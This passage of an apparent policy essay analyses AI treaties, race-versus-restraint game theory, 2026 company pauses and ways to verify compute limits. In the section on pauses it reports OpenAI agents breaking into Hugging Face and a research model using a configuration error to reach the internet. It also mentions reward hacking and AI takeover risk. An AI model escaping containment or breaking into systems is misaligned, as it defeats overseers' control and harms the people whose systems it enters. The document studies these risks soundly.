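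A related fear is that a treaty would push the work into secret state programmes. If the United States and China both banned frontier research but secretly funded it, the race would continue without published results or outside tests. Private researchers could move to countries that hadn't signed the treaty, or stay at home and rent computers in those countries. The larger a programme inspectors could miss, the more serious these risks would be.

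A weak agreement might also make a better one less likely. Governments that signed it could tell voters that they had dealt with AI, and a treaty that failed in public would discredit the next proposal. Suppose a weak treaty would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and a strong one would cut it by 20. Signing the weak one is then a mistake only if it lowers the chance of getting the strong one by more than 10 percentage points. Somebody who gives a strong treaty a 40 per cent chance could reasonably fear this. If the chance is only 5 per cent, it cannot fall that far, so the objection should worry people more if they are optimistic about getting a strong treaty.

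Other critics fear that a temporary pause would become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended operation of its older nuclear plants for three months and later closed all its reactors. Biologists, by contrast, soon lifted the pause they had called in 1974 on some experiments with recombinant DNA. An AI pause might become permanent, as Germany's did, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe.

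Ending a pause would also become more frightening the longer it lasted. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, developers could afford four times as much after a five-year pause and 16 times as much after ten years. Governments afraid of a sudden jump might extend the pause again. As computing became cheaper, they would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines, and some critics think this would lead to a global police state.

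Finke's expiry date and gradual increases in the cap would reduce this danger. It also seems unlikely that one treaty could be both too weak to stop a secret programme in China and strong enough to police the whole world. But it could bind open societies tightly while barely constraining closed ones, which is a good reason to insist on equal inspections.

Supporters of weak agreements reply that even a flawed one can delay the danger. The Iran deal did so for three and a half years, and Iran's stockpile became most alarming after the limits broke down. But a delay helps only if it slows the right people. If the United States paused alone, Chinese companies would soon catch up, and the pause would change who leads without making anyone safer.

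Weak institutions can also improve with experience. Inspectors who spend a few years checking modest limits learn what cheating looks like and which measurements they can trust, and some of that knowledge would survive if the treaty collapsed. Governments may then strengthen the rules, as they did in 1987 when they followed the Vienna Convention with binding limits on ozone-destroying chemicals. But this doesn't always happen. New climate plans under the Paris Agreement were due in February 2025, and Finke notes that only 57 of 194 governments had submitted one by September.

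The risk of joining a weak agreement depends on what its members have to give up. A state that reports accidents to a rival, for instance through the channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September, loses little if the rival reports nothing back. But it could lose a great deal if it stops training while the rival continues in secret. Governments could therefore begin with reporting and shared testing at little risk, but should be much slower to accept a training limit they can't verify.

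## Whether companies and states would rather race or hold back

Whether more effort would bring a strong AI institution closer depends partly on which game the parties think they are playing. The payoff tables for the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock can show how much trust, patience or fear the parties would need for restraint to make sense. AI companies' actions in the second half of 2026 provide limited evidence about which table fits them.

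### How sure each side must be of the others

In the stag hunt, each state has to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back for holding back to be the better choice, so coordination can fail simply because both believe it is impossible. More players make the threshold harder to reach. If five companies are in a stag hunt that a single racer can spoil, each must be two-thirds sure that all four rivals will hold back. A company that treats its rivals' decisions as independent has to be about 90 per cent sure of each one. If it is only 80 per cent sure of each, the chance that all four hold back is 41 per cent.

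These decisions need not be independent, though. Companies that watch each other closely will tend to hold back together or race together, and an agreement that takes effect only once everyone has signed links their choices even more closely. There is therefore more hope for a pause if the four company heads in Grace's question decide *together* than if each had to decide alone.

### How patient they must be

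The threat of later punishment can keep states cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but its effect depends on how much leaders care about later rounds. Game theorists represent this with a discount factor, δ, the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. A low δ can mean that a leader is impatient or doubts there will be a next round.

If each state would respond to a breach by racing in every later round, a state that complies earns 3 a round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor. A state that cheats earns 5 once and then 1 a round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Complying is at least as good as cheating when δ is 0.5 or more.

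If cheating goes undetected for *k* rounds, the cheater gets 5 in each of those rounds, and complying is at least as good as cheating only when δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

| Rounds before discovery | Smallest δ at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

In other words, leaders must care at least half as much about the time when cheating would be discovered as about the present. If discovery takes a year, most governments probably meet this condition, though perhaps not in the months before an election.

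If a state cheats and wins decisively, the others can no longer punish it by racing. Let *w* be the chance that a cheat wins before anyone notices, and suppose a winner goes on collecting 5 in every later round. Restraint then holds only if δᵏ × (1 − *w*) is at least 0.5, where δ measures patience and k is the number of rounds before discovery. With δ at 0.95 and k at 4, *w* can be no higher than about 39 per cent. If *w* is above 50 per cent, restraint fails however patient the states are.

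Some scholars doubt that the prize is so large. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the first country to build AI that matches people at every mental task could dominate the rest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, and analysts who expect spies to erase any lead quickly. But *w* is whatever leaders believe it to be, and the same paper quotes Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

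Patience can also make a deal harder to reach. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon argued that states must first agree on terms and then enforce them, and that caring about the future makes enforcement easier but bargaining harder. The longer a deal will last, the more it is worth holding out for better terms. Suppose a state could sign now and get 3 a round, or race for one more round, get 1, and then sign on terms that give it 3.5 a round. Holding out is better if δ is above 0.8. A government that patient would keep an agreement but might delay signing it, and if both sides hold out, neither gets the better terms. Negotiations over an AI treaty meant to last decades could become a long fight over whether it would preserve the American lead.

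### How the fear of a catastrophe changes the game

Fear of a catastrophe worth −20 to each state can turn a deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and it can also turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If any race has a chance *x* of ending in that catastrophe, racing alone is worth 5(1 − *x*) − 20*x*, or 5 − 25*x*. Once *x* exceeds 8 per cent, this is less than the 3 that each state gets from joint restraint. Neither state then wants to race if its rival holds back, though each would still race if its rival did.

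| Perceived risk | Racing alone | Both race | Restraining alone | Confidence needed in the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 1 | 0 | None is enough |
| 5% | 3.75 | −0.05 | −1 | None is enough |
| 10% | 2.5 | −1.1 | −2 | 64% |
| 20% | 0 | −3.2 | −4 | 21% |
| 30% | −2.5 | −5.3 | −6 | 11% |

Fear therefore removes the temptation to cheat and, as it grows, reduces how much the two sides have to trust each other. A state that sees a 20 per cent risk should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race, because it has so much to gain if the rival holds back too.

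If a catastrophe were worth −100, the threshold would be about 2 per cent instead of 8. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the case for racing with a milder dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 4, joint restraint 3, a joint race 2 and restraining alone 0. With a catastrophe at −20, their game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe from racing reaches about 4 per cent. They warn against reading much into the figures beyond the order in which they rank the outcomes.

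The risk in the table is the risk that leaders perceive. If the true risk were 30 per cent and both governments put it at 5, they would race. If the true risk were zero and both put it at 20, they could well hold back, and would lose some benefits without reducing any risk. Persuasion, research and accidents can change which game the governments are playing, even if the technology stays the same.

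Safety research could leave everyone worse off by making a race somewhat safer. Suppose it cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 6, and both governments know it. At 10 per cent, two states that trusted each other would have held back and got 3 each. At 6 per cent, racing alone is worth 3.5, so both race and each ends up with −0.26. Inspectors and penalties could prevent this if they deter cheating once fear of the risk no longer does.

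Real developers also choose how careful to be while they race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model this choice in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that all goes well.

In one example, two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.2, because at any higher level the other team could overtake it by skimping on safety. That leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If each team instead values a rival's safe victory at 60 per cent of its own, the leader can raise its safety to 0.5. The other team would have to cut its own safety to just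 under 0.3 to overtake the leader, and it does equally well by letting the leader win, since 60 per cent of 0.5 is also 0.3.

In this model, hostility between teams makes disaster more likely, and so can adding teams. Better information about rivals' capabilities can also increase the danger, since a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to cut corners. This is a reason to be careful about what an AI agreement makes public. Inspectors need to know whether a company is keeping to a limit, but telling them that is different from telling the company's competitors how close behind they are.

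### The recent case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the case for racing rests on the beliefs that human-level AI is feasible soon, that it would bring dominance, that national security depends on who gets it, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. They first accept these beliefs for the sake of argument and still conclude that racing is against a country's own interest. Racing makes several catastrophes more likely, including an AI takeover, a preventive war by a rival, and the misuse of AI that works as intended. These depend on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to address the others.

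Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might not win a race, and that racing could make war more likely. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two rivals could each believe they were ahead and would win a war.

The best argument against holding back is that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing AI down would slow their work too. Amodei accepts a version of this for 2023. He wrote in September 2026 that a pause then would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, slowing down would do more good now than it would have in 2023.

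The papers give leaders good reasons to rethink their payoffs, but leaders who aren't persuaded will keep racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think this certainty is implausible and that a country can influence what its opponent does.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

Company heads have said for years that they would accept limits. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to cap how much the most advanced AI could improve each year, and that the world would probably need an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. No such cap followed, but in 2026 some companies began to slow parts of their work.

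In July, employees of frontier AI companies sent the US government a petition on the pacing of AI development. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports 1,134 signatories, and IFP's figure of over 1,300 may include people who signed later. Signing cost them no money, though it may have put their careers at some risk. The signatories asked the government to act, so the petition is better evidence of what employees want than of what their employers would give up.

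OpenAI has stopped training its most capable models at least twice. The Russian magazine Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* describes a two-week pause after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The pause became public in August. The largest planned training run for one model stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimates needs about 20 per cent as much computing as the models being monitored. Companies have put numbers on few other burdens of restraint.

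The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted systems, then repaired the previously unknown flaws they found. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls the pause "a real competitive cost" but gives no figure.

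Amodei's September essay was more ambitious. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies then agree on common standards and limits, and that governments finally seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, which means giving up some secrecy, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would admit them too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk backed the call to slow down but doubted that research would slow, and suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. A company that only withheld new capabilities from the public could still race to develop them in private.

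On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic was slowing its own work. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He considered six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often a few months apart. Six weeks is also about a fifth of the seven-month average lead over Chinese models that Epoch AI measured.

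Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but none of these accounts gives a figure. Scripps News also reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. That would cost more than a training delay, but Mathur mentions only the training delay.

Share prices don't provide the missing figure. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion by listing its shares on 19 November, so it already had the money when it announced the delay. Its value peaked at $2 trillion on the first day, then settled at around $1.3 trillion. Other AI shares were also falling, so it would be a mistake to blame the drop on the delay.

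### Looking for something to limit

OpenAI's statement of 30 November proposes that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing their safeguards are good enough. The first test would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI has so far committed to giving up very little. As Constantin points out, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

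In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity as a yardstick. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Pachocki reports that its logarithm, measured on OpenAI's own computer code, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the later model.

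Pachocki expects further large jumps in ability between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a threshold like this until they reach a definite milestone, such as a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning.

Perplexity has an advantage over a cap on computing because it reflects much of the progress developers make in doing more with the same chips. But it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not what developers add afterwards. Pachocki admits this, and also that companies' scores are hard to compare because they use different test data.

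*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied to OpenAI's "AI speed limit" proposal on 4 December with figures. They compare log-perplexity with a general ability score, on which higher is better.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
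| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same perplexity but very different abilities. A perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also argues that companies could easily manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can teach it to cheat to get the reward. He would combine several safeguards, including tests of ability after all training, outside auditors, and a wait before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

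Kaplan's objection to a single yardstick is persuasive, and it isn't an objection to limits. But the exchange also resembles Fearon's bargaining problem. Two companies that both want a limit may each prefer one that restricts the other more, and there are good technical arguments for many different limits. They could argue over the choice for a long time while both keep training models.

Both companies gave something up in the exchange, because pretraining figures show rivals how fast a company is progressing. Pachocki acknowledges this drawback, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks OpenAI for accepting it.

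### Why short pauses are weak evidence

A pause is good evidence that a company wants restraint only if a company that wanted to race would probably not have paused. OpenAI's agents had been escaping onto the internet, and almost any company would stop to fix that, if only to avoid lawsuits and the theft of its models. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a company prefers joint restraint. If such a company had an 80 per cent chance of pausing briefly and a company committed to racing had a 60 per cent chance, seeing a short pause should raise the observer's estimate only to 47 per cent. A year-long halt would be much stronger evidence. If the chances of a halt were 30 per cent and 3 per cent respectively, seeing one would raise the estimate from 40 to 87 per cent.

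Anthropic's delay is somewhat better evidence of a willingness to hold back than OpenAI's pauses, because no incident forced it. But security work can benefit the company that does it. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems, and a developer that expected to win the race would also want to protect its secrets.

Statements are even weaker evidence, since a leading company can gain from a rule that slows everybody. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace, and asks why anyone would let the industry regulate itself. Anthropic's record is also mixed, since The Next Web reports that the company weakened its safety pledge earlier in 2026 to keep up with competitors.

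Racing is weak evidence of preferences too. A company that would prefer a joint pause will still race in a prisoner's dilemma, and in a stag hunt it will race if it doubts that the others will pause. Amodei says that in 2022 Anthropic had a working version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and held it back for fear of starting an arms race, a decision he calls "very commercially expensive" in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. He puts the delay at roughly six months in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). OpenAI launched ChatGPT anyway. Anthropic had held back alone, so its later decision to compete hard is weak evidence of what it would have done if the others had stopped.

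It is more useful to compare what a company does alone with what it would accept if everyone were bound. Amodei wants a law that would stop companies from using a much more capable new model for AI research for its first 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days. A company that wants joint restraint but fears falling behind would ask for a longer wait than it would adopt alone. A company with deadlock preferences would have no reason to ask for the longer wait unless it expected the law to hurt its rivals more or never to pass.

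A company would provide better evidence by promising to stop at a specific numerical limit if named rivals did the same, and by giving outsiders the power to check. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published such a promise by early December, though Amodei has asked for a law under which regulators could block his own company's training runs.

### From companies to governments

Even companies that want a limit may be unable to agree on one by themselves. Amodei says that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because an agreement between rivals to hold back a product can violate competition law. A government can permit such an agreement among its own companies, inspect them, and fine or shut down any that cheat. This makes the prisoner's dilemma among them much easier to resolve, but no government has that power over both the United States and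 China.

Amodei calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so his position depends on perceived risk, as in the table. His insistence that a slowdown must not let China overtake, reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, is unlikely to reassure Beijing.

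Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American leaders who treat a Chinese race as certain are underestimating the chance that China would hold back, and in a stag hunt the best choice depends on that chance. By racing in response, they could cause the race they fear. If Rendall and colleagues are wrong, an American offer of restraint would need inspectors to verify compliance from the start.

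## Whether compliance with AI limits can be checked

An offer of restraint backed by inspections can still fail, because inspections can also show a rival where a state is weak. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this as the main obstacle to agreements that limit weapons. They argue that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why these agreements are rare, because states can prove that they are complying by giving their rivals enough access, and often refuse to do so.

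### Enough openness but not too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state has a reason to arm in secret and another tries to monitor it. Inspectors must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather abandon the agreement and exploit what it has learned. If deterring cheating takes more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides.

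The earlier prisoner's dilemma can show how this happens. With a penalty of 4, inspectors had to catch cheats at least half the time. The watching state gets 3 if it keeps the agreement. If it breaks the agreement, both sides race, and it gets 1 plus the value of the secrets its inspectors have seen. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat, and suppose the secrets are worth *gp*, since inspectors who catch more cheats also see more of everything else. The watching state keeps the agreement only if 1 + *gp* is no more than 3, so *p* can't exceed 2/*g*.

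| Value of the secrets (*g*) | Lowest *p* that deters cheating | Highest *p* that is safe | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | Yes |
| 3 | 50% | 67% | Yes |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | Barely |
| 5 | 50% | 40% | No |

When *g* is 5, any inspection close enough to deter cheating is unsafe. Doubling the penalty to 8 would help, because inspectors would then have to catch only a quarter of cheats. An inspection method that revealed fewer secrets would also help. But if undetected cheating could bring lasting dominance, inspectors would have to catch about nine cheats in ten, and an agreement would be possible only if *g* were below about 2.2.

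The theory also implies that if inspectors could learn whether a state was complying and nothing else, an agreement would be possible however strong the temptation to cheat. A state that saw its rival start to arm could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. This fits AI less well, because a developer that has not trained a model for a year can't respond as it would have if it had kept going. It still explains why so much research on AI verification is about what information to keep from inspectors.

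Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in several periods. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments therefore never felt sure the weapons were gone, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could monitor without inspectors. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared inspectors would discover its weaknesses. These cases show that the conflict can wreck an agreement, but because Coe and Vaynman chose them, they don't show how often it does.

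### Technology with many uses

The conflict is sharper for technology that has both military and civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) assesses 24 kinds of military technology by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use and how widely armies and businesses use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a close inspection reveals more about unrelated activities when the technology is widely used.

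| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". AI software seems to belong there, since a model that finds flaws in a bank's computers can help protect the bank or rob it. Limits on the computing behind frontier AI are more promising. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* places this computing somewhere between missiles in fixed silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, where the same vat may produce beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon. A large training cluster takes up a building, uses a lot of electricity and needs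 specialised chips. But the same cluster may serve businesses, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

The wording of a limit can make violations easier to recognise. The draft treaty from MIRI would cap every large training run, so inspectors would only have to establish a run's size, not its purpose. Measuring a model's danger directly would be much harder. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, inspectors used radiation detectors to tell the banned SS-20 from a permitted missile that looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that nobody has a comparable instrument for AI, because methods for examining the inside of a model don't yet give conclusive results.

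### From the chip factory to the data centre

Inspectors can estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, but they first have to know where the chips are. New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the rules in Plan A, the scenario that depends on a US–China agreement by 2029. Chip factories would register with their government and admit inspectors. Companies that bought chips would do the same, and would need permission to resell them. Data centres would have to register, pass security checks and publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs.

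Critics called this a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines in much the same way, from the factory to the pharmacy, with little effect on their price. The comparison holds only while the rules apply to chip factories and large data centres.

Companies bought many chips before anyone thought of registering them. To find these chips, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, whistleblowers, intelligence work and inspections of suspicious sites. The United States and China would also each run their own checks, so neither would have to rely on a joint agency.

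Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing, especially whether they were training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues propose first giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the checking, but engineers still have to develop them.

Continuous access would need a large staff by the standards of arms control. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or just over two per facility. The body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has about 100 inspectors. Keeping two inspectors on duty at each site at all hours takes a team of about ten, so 200 data centres would need 2,000 inspectors. At $300,000 each,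 they would cost $600 million a year. That is about a tenth of 1 per cent of what the largest cloud companies expected to invest in 2026, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. To confirm that a run stayed below a limit, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site had, how they were connected, how heavily they were used and what data passed between them. War on the Rocks warns that inspectors could then work out how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks were, which sites did national security work and how a leading laboratory organised its training. Even a series of brief reports that a site was complying could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments when combined with satellite images and hiring records. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

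A War on the Rocks article therefore calls for a system in which the inspected side can check exactly what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. No one knows whether it is possible to build one that would withstand a hostile government.

### Tools that reveal less

Shutting down data centres would be the simplest AI agreement to check today, but also among the most disruptive. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who claims no expertise in the field, argues that a pause agreed now would probably mean such a shutdown, checked by inspectors and satellites. A closed data centre uses little electricity and is fairly easy to recognise, but people would lose the AI services that ran there. Better verification tools would allow the data centres to reopen. If this is right, verification technology affects how much a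 treaty would disrupt more than whether anyone could check it.

Researchers have built prototypes of several such tools. One of them, FlashProve, proves which model produced a reply without revealing the model's weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic and its partners tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters. The operator first commits to one set of weights, which takes about 39 minutes. The operator can then supply a mathematical proof that those weights produced a particular reply, and a checker can confirm the proof in about 17 seconds.

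Making the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model normally, so proving every reply would be impractical. But inspectors could ask for proofs of a random sample. Proving one reply in 10,000 would add less than 1 per cent to the total computing. If an operator secretly used a different model for 1 per cent of its replies, proofs of 300 randomly chosen replies would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing the switch.

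FlashProve weakens Leicht's argument that verification would put model weights at risk, at least for models in use. But it proves nothing about training or about what the other chips in the building are doing. It also comes with no guarantee that its paper, formal proofs and working code describe the same system, so a suspicious government would have to compare them by hand.

Other tools check for training more directly. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes software from Lucid Computing that runs in a protected part of a chip and reports, with a yes or no, whether the chip is training a model. Amodo Design reruns parts of a data centre's work and compares the results to confirm that the site is running an approved model and not training a new one. Both work only if the people being checked cooperate.

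| Measure | What it could establish | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Where large data centres are and whether they are running | In use for other purposes |
| Resident inspectors | How many chips a declared site has | In use for other treaties |
| Proof of which model gave a reply | Whether a declared model is really in use | Prototype |
| Rerunning samples of work | Whether a site did the work it declared | Prototype |
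| Yes-or-no reports from protected software | Whether a chip is training a model | In development |
| Tamper-resistant monitoring on chips | The same, with fewer inspections | Proposed |
| Remote off-switch held by both countries | Whether either country can stop the chips | Proposed |

No single measure has to be reliable if inspectors use several. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, think that at least six layers of checks are necessary, according to Free Times, including secure hardware, network monitoring, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. If each of six layers independently had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a cheat, together they would have an 88 per cent chance. That is close to the 90 per cent needed when a cheat could gain lasting dominance. But a capable government would try to defeat several layers at once, so the true figure would be lower.

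### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Tools for monitoring declared data centres can't find undeclared ones. American officials planning for nuclear control judged in 1946 that inspection alone would fail. The damage a secret AI site could do depends on its size. The table assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly what a well-used Nvidia H100 can do at low precision. MIRI's draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations.

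| Hidden chips | Cost at 2025 prices | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 28 hours | 4 months |

The draft lets people keep up to 16 chips outside monitored sites, which looks safe by these figures. A secret site with 1,000 chips could break the cap within two weeks, but a run a hundred times larger than the cap would take it three years, and somebody might notice before it finished. A site with 10,000 chips could do that larger run in four months, so an annual inspection could easily come too late. However, that site would use more than ten megawatts of electricity, which makes it easier to find.

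Better algorithms make small sites more dangerous. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, after four years a developer would need only 1/81 as much. A site with 1,000 chips could then match, in two weeks, a run that takes 10²⁶ operations today. Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but after little more than four years it would have to reach 10²² operations, below which the draft requires no approval or monitoring.

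Computing also gets cheaper, by about 30 per cent a year according to Astral Codex Ten. Together with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, this would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $300,000 after four years. A treaty that controlled chip factories and banned research would slow both trends. If it held the gain from algorithms to 1.3-fold a year, for example, the 1,000-chip site would still need more than a year after four years of progress.

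The ban on research is much harder to check than the cap on computing, because research needs only skilled people and fairly small experiments. Inspectors can interview researchers and protect those who report violations, but they have nothing as easy to count as chips.

Lost and smuggled chips would also make compliance harder to check. Suppose the world had the equivalent of ten million H100s and inspectors could account for 99 per cent of them. The missing 100,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 12 days if one government had them all. To reduce the number missing to 1,000, inspectors would have to account for 99.99 per cent, which seems very unlikely in the first few years. Most missing chips would probably be broken or scattered among many owners, and those in use would eventually wear out. Inspectors who controlled new supplies could therefore become more confident each year,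 as long as smugglers didn't replace the old chips. Their initial records would also be better if countries could declare smuggled chips without punishment.

A developer might also divide a run among many places. War on the Rocks treats this as an accounting problem, because each company's records could look harmless until somebody added them together. Inspectors would therefore need records from every company and country involved. Each additional small secret site also raises the chance of discovery. If someone split 1,000 chips among 63 sites and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of exposure in a year, the chance that at least one was exposed would be 96 per cent.

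Counting chips does very little about stolen models. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of a huge training run without doing any training. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. FlashProve's prover can work through such a model with a single chip, though slowly, so a chip limit wouldn't stop someone from using a stolen model on a small scale. Running thousands of copies would still take a data centre. The main protection has to be good security where the weights are stored, and inspections can make the weights harder to secure by letting more people into the building.

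### What the two governments would accept

A government can reject a way of checking compliance even if it works. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but according to War on the Rocks, no technical expert had arrived at either number. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. The two governments also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

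Free Times reported in June 2026 that Washington considers verification tools too immature to support an AI treaty. Better tools could overcome that objection. But Beijing distrusts Western verification technology itself, citing a 2025 suggestion by American lawmakers to track AI chips and disable them remotely. Chinese officials rebuked Nvidia, which makes the chips. Plan A would let either country halt the chips, which is fairer than an American switch, but China would still have to believe that its own switch worked.

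International inspectors would need more access than Chinese or American law gives independent evaluators. In The Indian Express's *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public in mainland China. But neither country's law gives independent evaluators a right to remain inside a laboratory during training. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) study how past arms treaties organised their inspections and recommend starting with government oversight of laboratories while preparing an international body.

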